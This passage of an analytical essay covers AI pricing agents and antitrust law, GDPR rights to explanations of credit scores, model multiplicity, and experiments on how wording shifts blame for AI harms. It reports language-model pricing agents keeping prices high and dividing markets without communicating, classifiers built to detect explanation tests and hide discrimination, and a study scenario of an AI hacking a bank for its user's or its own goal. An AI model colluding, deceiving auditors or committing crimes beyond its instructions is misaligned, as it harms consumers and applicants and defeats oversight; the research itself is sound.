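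Avoiding price wars only partly explains why the agents kept prices high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, though 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price up or down for several rounds. This is consistent with rewarding price increases and punishing cuts, but sellers who just match each other's prices would show some of the same pattern.

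Other work extends the result beyond matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment where firms run by language models, each selling several goods, divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 finding by Affonso that online platforms and sellers can independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming the people those agents shop for.

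Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that in markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. They had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it. Competing stations may also have used the same supplier, so the rise could have come from a shared service or from programs that learned independently to keep prices high.

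### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements in restraint of trade, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. Neither makes a high price unlawful in itself. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without a full agreement. But EU courts allow a firm to adapt intelligently to its competitors' conduct, so parallel prices alone are not enough to establish a breach.

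EU law can still apply to some uses of shared software. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a limit on discounts. The EU Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it or could rebut the presumption with other evidence. The agencies did not have to speak to one another. In the firewood example, a message from the pricing service that both shops would now charge $8 might support the same presumption, but two separate programs would send no such message.

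One reason for requiring an agreement is that a shop owner knows whether she has made a deal with her rival, but she cannot know in advance which price a court will later consider too high. Another is that a court would need reliable figures for costs and demand to show that $8 is above the competitive price. If a bag cost each shop $6 instead of $4, $8 might be an ordinary price.

The legal scholar Donald Turner gave a further reason in 1962. In a market with few sellers, each has to consider how the others will react. A seller who expects her rival to match a price cut may decide on her own that the cut isn't worth making. A court could not easily order her to stop considering her rival's reaction, and if it told her what to charge, it would be regulating prices. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, arguing that a seller who raises her price expecting her rivals to follow is in effect making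 them an offer, which they accept by raising theirs.

It is even harder to find an agreement between separate learning programs. Because a program has no knowledge, the Singapore courts considered what its programmer knew. Here, a court taking that approach would have to consider two programmers who had never been in contact and had each told a program to make money. They may have known that prices would rise, but they would not have agreed on anything.

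### Rules about effects or about algorithms

These reasons assume that a seller's strategy is in her head. Courts cannot inspect a manager's plan to punish a rival, so they look for the communication that produced it. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argued that when software sets the prices, courts can inspect the program itself, or feed it a series of prices and record what it does. He proposed making it unlawful to use pricing algorithms with certain properties, which researchers would identify by comparing programs that had learned to collude with programs that had not.

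A rule based only on effects would be simpler and would treat every way of producing the $8 price alike. But it would bring back the problems of notice and proof that Harrington's rule largely avoids. Under that rule, a firm could test its program before using it, much as Calvano's group did with forced price cuts, and a seller with a lawful program could charge whatever price the program recommended.

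It is hard to define a property that competitive programs lack. If one firewood shop cuts its price to $6, an ordinary competitor will probably cut its own price too, so a cut in response proves little. Whether a shop later raises its price again is more informative. A shop that goes back to $8 alone earns $20 a week instead of $100, so raising the price makes sense only if the other shop is likely to follow. A regulator could test for that pattern, but Calvano and colleagues found that their programs punished price cuts in very different ways from one run to the next, even though the researchers could look up what each program would do in all 225 situations.

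Language models have no such table, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass a test with one set of instructions and fail it with another. A regulator would need to test the model with the instructions and data that the seller uses. Prosecutors already expect businesses to know something about their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But ignoring this advice does not amount to agreeing on a price with another firm.

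### RealPage and the shared service

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters sued, alleging that the defendants had conspired to inflate rents and exchanged competitively sensitive information, according to the renters' law firms Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). Such cases are difficult because each landlord has a contract with the software company, not with the other landlords. To prove price-fixing among the landlords, the renters would have had to show that the landlords had some understanding with one another, for example that each accepted the recommendations because it knew the others would.

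No court has decided whether they did. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements (Monterose, in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026). The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

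The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage, and a judge in North Carolina approved their settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current nonpublic data to recommend rents. A group of states says the settlement does not resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

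### California, New York and New Jersey

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers all markets. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices. The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025). Using or distributing such an algorithm is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy or other agreement to restrain trade. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a separate provision forbids anyone to coerce another business into adopting the recommended price. For example, a pricing service might threaten to drop a firewood shop that refused to charge $8.

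Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may not prohibit much that was legal before, since it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The larger change may be in procedure. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a plaintiff now has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes it easier to start a case when the evidence fits either explanation. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the lower standard will apply in federal court.

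New York went further, but only for rented homes. Its law, in force since 15 December 2025, concerns software that performs a "coordinating function". The text, New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), defines this as collecting rents or similar information from two or more owners or managers, analysing it by computer and recommending rents or other terms. Subsection 2 covers software suppliers and others who knowingly or recklessly facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete. Under subsection 3, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement.

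Subsection 3 keeps the word "agreement" but treats following a pricing program's recommendation as enough to establish one. Landlords need not have had an understanding with each other, and rents need not have gone up. As worded, the subsection would also make a landlord liable for following a recommendation to lower a rent.

RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent, and called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026)). She objected that the provision did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data, so it would apply to a landlord who hired a consultant to analyse publicly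 advertised rents with software.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the order does not affect subsection 2 or prevent private plaintiffs from suing under subsection 3. The attorney general asked the court to reconsider on 14 October, and two weeks later RealPage urged the court to keep the order in place (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

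New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is tied to competitors' nonpublic information and to parallel pricing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks this may make the Act harder to challenge on the same grounds. The table shows how each law applies to a shared service and to separate programs that have access only to posted prices.

| Law | Shared pricing service | Separate learning programs |
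|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Sellers and supplier, if they are part of an agreement | Neither |
| California AB 325 | Sellers and supplier, if they are part of an agreement; anyone who coerces a seller to adopt a price | Neither |
| New York, subsection 2 (rented homes) | Supplier, if it knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement | Neither |
| New York, subsection 3 (rented homes; the attorney general cannot enforce it at present) | Landlords who follow the recommendations | Possibly the landlords |
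| New Jersey FAIR Act (rented homes, from July 2027) | Landlords who pay for the service, and the supplier | Probably neither |

The line between the two columns is not always clear. If each firewood shop gave its rival's posted prices to the same commercial language model, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but there would still be no conspiracy. In New York, a landlord's own program could fall under subsection 3 if it collected other landlords' advertised rents and recommended a rent to her. The provision may therefore apply to independent learning, but only because it covers public data, and the judge objected to that coverage.

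Since the experiments appeared, a seller who tells a program to maximise long-run profit has had reason to expect that it might keep prices high. That could count against her in a negligence case, but it is not enough under a rule that requires an agreement, because she can foresee her rival's prices without having agreed to them.

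## A refused phone contract and the explanation the law requires

A seller can lawfully use a pricing program without being able to explain its prices, but European data protection law is stricter about software that makes decisions about people. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A list of weights and a sentence about the person's income could both fit that phrase, so courts have to decide which descriptions of a decision are good enough.

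The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. In 2019 a federal court agreed that the firm had broken the GDPR, because it had given CK neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to because it thought the firm had already told her enough.

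The information the firm had given CK did not fit the refusal. It gave her a particularly high credit rating, while the profile the firm had actually generated showed her as unable to afford even €10 a month, according to Richard de la Tour (2024) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was writing as an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) before it decides a case.

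CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula and an explanation of every value in it. To check the firm's account, CK would also need the details of at least 25 comparable people scored by the same rule at about the same time. But Austrian courts treat such algorithms as trade secrets, and the other people had data protection rights of their own. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how detailed the information had to be, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what to do about the trade secrets.

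### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable her to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The firm also cannot refuse to explain a calculation on the grounds that it is complicated.

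The Court based this answer on the purpose of the information. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in CK's position the right to put their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do if all they have is a formula they don't understand. Richard de la Tour had similarly argued that an explanation a non-expert can understand is more meaningful than a complex formula.

The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, treats this as part of the duty, but in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". In a circular to financial firms, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), also describes it as an option. The authority warns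 that a general description of a firm's method will probably not be enough, because the explanation has to concern the individual's own case.

Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal. If a firm believes the information contains secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. CK may therefore never see the weights. The Vienna court had pointed out that people can neither check nor use information that only a judge has seen.

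### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose that a lender scores loan applicants with a formula in which I is monthly income in hundreds of euros, Y is years at the current address and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years:

score = 300 + 4I + 10Y − 50M

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 400. Maria earns €2,500 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 100 + 20 − 50 = 370, so the lender refuses her.

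The lender could explain this by giving Maria the weights and the arithmetic, or by telling her which factors counted most. A typical successful applicant, who earns €2,800, has lived at the same address for five years and has missed no payments, scores 462. Maria's score is 92 points lower, with 50 of those points due to her missed payment, 30 to her address and 12 to her income.

The lender could also describe the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Three more years at her address would have been enough, as would another €750 a month or a record with no missed payment. Which of these is smallest depends on how one compares years with euros.

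Finally, it could explain its policy. Suppose it earns €100 from a loan that is repaid and loses €1,900 on one that isn't. It breaks even if 5% of borrowers default, which is the rate among past borrowers who scored 400. Among those who scored 370, the rate was 7%, so a hundred loans to people like Maria would earn €9,300 and lose €13,300.

| Explanation | What the applicant can do | What an auditor can do | What an engineer can do |
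|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Check the arithmetic, if the formula is short | Score many applicants and compare groups | Find and correct a faulty weight |
| Factors that counted | Notice an error, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed | Look for a forbidden factor or a substitute for one | Notice a factor with too much influence |
| Smallest change | Decide whether to wait, appeal or apply elsewhere | Change only an applicant's birthplace and see if the result changes | Find applicants whose result depends on a trivial difference |
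| Policy | Argue that the policy is unfair or should not apply to her | Check whether the policy is lawful and whether the lender follows it | Learn what the model should achieve, but not how to repair it |

The first three explanations cover only the scoring system. The weights describe the algorithm, and the smallest change describes its function. The policy also covers the lender, who chose the cutoff. This difference matters in CK's case because one firm calculated the score and another refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, but an account of the score alone would not show why the phone company set its cutoff where it did.

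Maria could follow a formula with three weights, and the Court objected only to complex formulas. If the formula had 300 weights, it would probably be more useful to tell her the smallest change that would have got her accepted. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended this kind of explanation in 2017, partly because a company can give it without revealing how its model works. But Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan later pointed out that one change in a person's life often brings others. If Maria moves to another town for a job that pays €750 more, she gains 30 points for income and loses 20 for her address. Her new score is 380, and the lender refuses her again.

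### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives a general account of why one event can have several good explanations. He held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question's wording rarely settles what is being asked. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away.

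On his account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, the contrast class is the set of alternatives to it, and the relevance relation is the kind of reason the questioner wants. Maria's missed payment was the largest factor when she was compared with a typical successful applicant. Suppose her neighbour earns €3,500, has lived next door for one year and has also missed a payment. He scores exactly 400 and gets a loan. If Maria asks why the lender refused her but accepted him, the answer is her income, since they both missed a payment and she has been at her address longer.

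The relevance relation also differs from person to person. Maria wants a reason she can dispute or do something about, while an engineer wants to know which part of the software to change. Neither answer is the single true explanation.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what may count as relevant. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and count only the positions of the stars and planets as relevant. A true statement of those positions would then qualify as an explanation. With the same freedom, a lender could answer whichever question made it look best.

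The objection is a good one against a complete theory of explanation, but it is weaker against a legal right to an explanation. Under the GDPR, the explanation is meant to help the applicant contest the decision, and the CJEU's words "actually applied" exclude reasons that played no part in it. Her interests can therefore affect which of the actual reasons she is told, but not what those reasons were.

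### Matching explanations to the people who need them

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses Marr's levels to work out who needs which explanation. He takes his list of people from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who described everyone involved with a system that assesses loan risk. A bank teller who enters the data needs to know what the system does, including whether to type a date of birth with the year first. An employee who approves loans needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineers need to know how the system works so that they can change it.

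Zednik places both "what" and "why" questions at Marr's top level. "What" questions are about how the system's inputs relate to its outputs, and "why" questions are about the regularity in the world that this relation reflects, such as a tendency for people with low incomes to miss repayments. He illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. Someone who could answer only the "what" question would have trusted the network, because it classified the photographs correctly. But it did so only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

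According to Zednik, applicants mainly need answers to "why" questions. They should learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system represents those factors or calculates the result. He defends this partly on the grounds that a person's data belong to her, while the data structures and processes belong to the company.

CK's case suggests this division is too simple. Before she could ask why the firm had rated her so badly, she needed to know what rating it had given her, and it seems to have told her the wrong one. The CJEU also gave her a right to learn how the firm had used her data, which goes beyond a list of factors. Zednik's scheme is still a sensible default. It explains why the Court was right to think a formula would not help most applicants, and he accepts that two people in the same role may need different explanations.

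### When a readable explanation is wrong

A short, clear explanation can be false. Van Fraassen holds that a false statement does not answer the question, but Maria cannot tell from the lender's letter whether it is true. Matching the letter to her role, as Zednik recommends, makes it easier to understand but not more reliable.

The problem also arises when nobody intends to mislead. Companies often explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. If the simpler model matches the original for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive an explanation of a decision the original did not make. Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead. She thinks these are often just as accurate, although this is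 less plausible for images or text than for a table of incomes and payments.

A company can also exploit the gap. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex when given real people's data. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, test a model on artificial variations of a person's data. The classifiers detected these variations and switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations often left out the characteristic that had decided the real cases.

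A true explanation may mislead too. Suppose the lender's formula started from 340 points instead of 300 but took 40 points from anyone born abroad, and Maria was born abroad. She would still score 370. "You would have been accepted with no missed payment" would be true, since she would have scored 420. But she would also have been accepted, with 410, if she had not been born abroad. The lender could tell her about the missed payment and leave out her place of birth.

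Richard de la Tour thought that applicants should be able to check that the stated method led to the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a research group, questions how an explanation can be complete enough for that and still be concise and simple. The expert's request for 25 other cases shows how much information such a check may require. Maria's formula contains four numbers, a constant and three weights, so four suitably different cases would be enough to work them out, and the other 21 would test the result. For a neural network, many formulas could fit all 25 cases and still disagree about the next applicant, just as several algorithms can fit the same observations of a small network.

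Testing the system itself is better. An auditor with access could rerun Maria's application with no missed payment, then with a different birthplace, and compare the results with the letter. This suggests giving the applicant a short explanation and giving the authority enough access to check whether it is true. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets makes that possible, although its stated purpose is to decide what the applicant may see. Maria would still have to trust the authority, but that is more reasonable than trusting the company that refused her.

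### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

Even a perfectly truthful account of one model leaves out why the lender used that model. Suppose that the lender had also developed a second formula:

score = 300 + 6I + 5Y − 50M

Under the second formula, with the same cutoff, Maria scores 410 and gets the loan. A pensioner who receives €1,000 a month, has lived at the same address for seven years and has never missed a payment scores 410 on the first formula but 395 on the second, so he no longer gets a loan.

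Suppose each formula correctly predicts, for 9,000 of 10,000 past borrowers, whether they repaid. Each is wrong about 1,000 people, but these may be different people, so the formulas could disagree about as many as 2,000. When they disagree, only one is right, and because they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of these cases.

In a 2022 paper, Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas call this situation model multiplicity. A lender that chooses the most accurate model available can justify a refusal by saying that any other choice would have produced more mistakes. It cannot say this to Maria if an equally accurate model would have accepted her. In van Fraassen's terms, accuracy may explain why the lender used the first formula rather than a less accurate one, but not why it used the first rather than the second.

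The disagreement can be large. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun reported in 2020 that, on a well-known criminal justice dataset, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people.

Black and her co-authors also see an opportunity here, because a lender with several equally accurate models can choose the one that is easiest to explain or that treats different groups most equally. This makes it harder for the lender to defend a discriminatory model as a commercial necessity. The lender is responsible for the choice even if chance settled it, for example through the random numbers used at the start of training.

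One objection is that a lender that cannot accept everyone must refuse somebody, and an arbitrary choice between equally good models wrongs nobody. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman partly agree. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not always wrong in itself, but becomes a serious problem when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a large part of life. Maria could apply to another lender if each used a different model, but she may be refused everywhere if they all buy scores from one agency.

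People in CK's position are exposed to this because credit agencies sell to many companies. Regulators have begun to limit the practice on other grounds. The data protection blog datenschutz-notizen reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

A more practical objection is that a lender cannot find every equally accurate model, and some applicant could always point to one that would have accepted her. This is true, but the lender can train a reasonable number of models and see which applicants' results differ between them. It could then average the models' scores or send those applicants to a human reviewer. Averaging makes the result depend less on one training run, though the lender still has to choose which models to include. Review costs more, but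 it uses human judgement where the evidence from the models is weakest. The lender does not owe Maria a loan just because one model would have accepted her, but it does owe her a better reason for refusing than its model's accuracy.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover cases where an employee uses a score but still makes a real decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, but not those for detecting financial fraud.

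The person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In a case like CK's, the deployers would usually include the phone company, which would have to explain how it had used the score and what else it had considered. The right therefore covers more than an explanation of the score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and a simple formula that people wrote by hand, like Maria's, may not count as an AI system.

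Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems in two stages. The duties for systems on the list that includes credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is unclear whether the delay covers it. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

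## Experiments on whether wording shifts blame

Maria's lender could write that its software had refused her, or that the lender had used software to refuse her. Both statements would be true, but they might lead her to blame different parties. Psychologists have tested whether such wording affects blame, in one case with a story about a picture.

### A portrait and its makers

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that a neural network had generated, for $432,500. The auction house had expected about $10,000. All the money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a young artist and programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused with few changes, received nothing. Christie's had advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind".

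Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based two experiments on the case. Participants read about a similar fictional artwork and the people behind it. An artist had trained the algorithm, a curator had chosen the picture and taken it to auction, a technologist had created the learning algorithm, and a crowd had supplied the training material. Participants rated the responsibility of each of them and of the AI. They also divided a monetary award among the humans if the picture had sold well, or a fine if it had broken copyright law.

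In the first experiment, all participants received the same description of the AI, but some thought of it as much more humanlike than others did. Participants above the median in how humanlike they considered the AI gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, while those below the median gave it 3.03. The first group also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and did not hold the artist less responsible.

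The second experiment varied the wording. Some participants read about a tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted on its own. Those who read about the AI artist held the AI and the technologist more responsible and the human artist less. They also gave the technologist more of the money and the human artist less. In both versions, the artist still ranked first among the humans, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

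Describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility from the artist, who worked directly with it, to someone less directly involved. This differs from what critics of humanlike language have warned of, which is that it could help everyone behind a system escape responsibility. Participants also did not simply blame whoever was closest to the event.

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's rating, the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. This may be a misprint, since the test statistic beside it implies about 0.005, which is still low. The cause of the differences is less clear because, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the agent version changed how the AI seemed to behave as well as the words used to describe it. If an AI works on its own, the artist has done less, and participants could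 reasonably give the artist less credit.

### Two accounts of Dr. A.I.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, kept the events in the two versions of their story much more similar. Participants read about Dr. A.I., a chatbot that suggested a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died. The table shows the main differences between the versions.

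| | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" | It "was designed to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" |
| Information | "what it knew about users' symptoms" | "the company's data about users' symptoms" |
| Mistake | "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" | The dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

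The agent version makes Dr. A.I. the subject of the verbs and, by using "tried" and "knew", also describes it as having a purpose and knowledge. Whether such words are accurate is a separate question, which experiments like the one with insecure code address more directly.

Petersen and Almor analysed the answers of 122 students, who rated responsibility from 1 to 100. The AI's rating averaged 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, and the company's averaged 72.1 and 69.3 respectively. Individual answers varied so widely that these differences mean very little. Many participants chose the bottom, the middle or the top of the scale for the AI, a pattern the averages don't show.

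For this reason, Petersen and Almor used a regression that uses only the order of the ratings, and let the effect of wording vary with participants' experience with AI. Only less experienced participants held the AI more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032 for the interaction). The effect of wording by itself was just short of significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

They also report that the agent version lowered the company's responsibility, even though the company's average responsibility was slightly higher in that version. Both results can be true, because in a regression with an interaction the coefficient for wording may describe its effect at one level of experience, not its average effect. But the averages don't support their broader conclusion that the agent wording led everyone to hold the company less responsible.

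The study is suggestive at best. Petersen and Almor predicted the interaction for the AI in advance, which counts in its favour, but 122 students is a small sample for detecting whether wording affects two groups differently. The "more experienced" students were not experts, since the median participant rated their own experience at 10 out of 100. Experience was more closely related to the answers than wording was. The least experienced quarter gave the AI an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

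### A larger study that found almost no effect

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

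Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible for the harm in short stories, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. For each story, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least (3). Among those who read about language models, the AI's average rank changed by 0.01 after the humanlike version and by 0.07 after the other version.

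Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. For the AI's rank, the results were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The figures for the user and the developer were between six and seven. By the usual conventions, this is moderate evidence that the wording made no difference, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect a difference.

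Hou's result contradicts Petersen and Almor's less directly than it may seem to. Petersen and Almor's students read one description of a particular chatbot and then judged that chatbot. Hou's participants read about AI in general and then judged other systems, in stories worded the same for everyone. If wording affects only how people judge the case it describes, the effect could easily disappear in Hou's design. Petersen and Almor's design is closer to the situation of a juror hearing two lawyers describe the same accident, while Hou's is closer to that of someone reading about AI in the news.

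The measures also differ, and rankings can miss changes that separate ratings would show. If a reader's rating of the AI's responsibility rises from 20 to 40 out of 100, but she still considers the user and the developer more responsible, her ranking stays the same.

To check whether reading could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues had another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a much worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their responsibility rankings did not detectably change. The evidence favoured no change for the user and the developer, and was inconclusive for the AI. This shows that one reading session can alter some opinions about AI, but not that it can alter these rankings. An article arguing that developers should answer for their systems' mistakes would have tested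 that better.

### Does blaming the AI help the company?

In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre offered early COVID-19 vaccines to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders attributed the oversight to a "very complex" algorithm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used this incident and others like it to study whether people who see a mind in an AI blame the humans less.

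In Joo's first study, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so the second study varied the description of the AI. One group read about "an artificial intelligence", and the other read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Participants rated each party separately from 1 to 7. They blamed Tay more than the unnamed AI, but they did not blame anyone else significantly less.

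In the third study, Joo again measured blame as shares of 100%. The AI, which showed violent videos to a small child, was described either as just an algorithm or as a guitar player called Tony who could "make intentional decisions". When it was described as Tony, the AI received a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one, though the company's share was still larger than Tony's. The evidence for these shifts is weak, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.045 on one-sided tests. Two-sided tests, which allow for a change in either direction, would roughly double both figures and put them above the usual threshold of 0.05.

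Asking readers to divide a fixed total of blame can produce this pattern even if their view of the company doesn't change. Suppose a reader thinks the company deserves 8 points of blame and the AI 2. If she has to divide 100% between them, she gives the company 80%. After learning about the AI's hobbies, she raises the AI's blame to 4 points and leaves the company's at 8. The company's share then falls to 67%.

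Separate ratings are the better test of whether an AI serves as a scapegoat, because they let participants blame the AI more without blaming the company less. They might, as Joo suggests, make it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles. Shares of blame matter more when people must divide a fixed sum, as jurors do when they split damages among defendants. But software has no money and is not a legal person, so a share that jurors assigned to it would not settle who should pay.

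### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found much larger differences, but mostly by changing what happened in the story. In the basic version, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack into bank accounts. In a second version, he tells it to hack the bank. In a third, he only talks about his political plans, and the AI develops a goal of gaining influence and robs the bank to further it. Participants rated the AI and Brown separately, each from 0 to 100.

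| Who chose what | Causality (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Foreseeability (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chose both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

Most of this is a sensible response to the facts, since a man who orders a robbery has more reason to expect one than a man who only asks for money. But participants also considered the robbery quite foreseeable for the AI. They were rating the AI's own foresight, which is a description at the intentional level, so this is not foreseeability in the legal sense.

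Participants treated the AI somewhat differently from a person. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human chose to rob the bank. Participants gave the human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. When the robber was only following instructions, the rating was 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to refuse.

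Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found during testing that the AI could attack banks, but released the AI anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both, which agrees with Rane's view that a company should not benefit from failing to investigate. However, the comparison is confounded because Brown had ordered the hacking only in the first version. Adding the developer also reduced the ratings for Brown, especially when he had asked only for money, but changed little in those for the AI.

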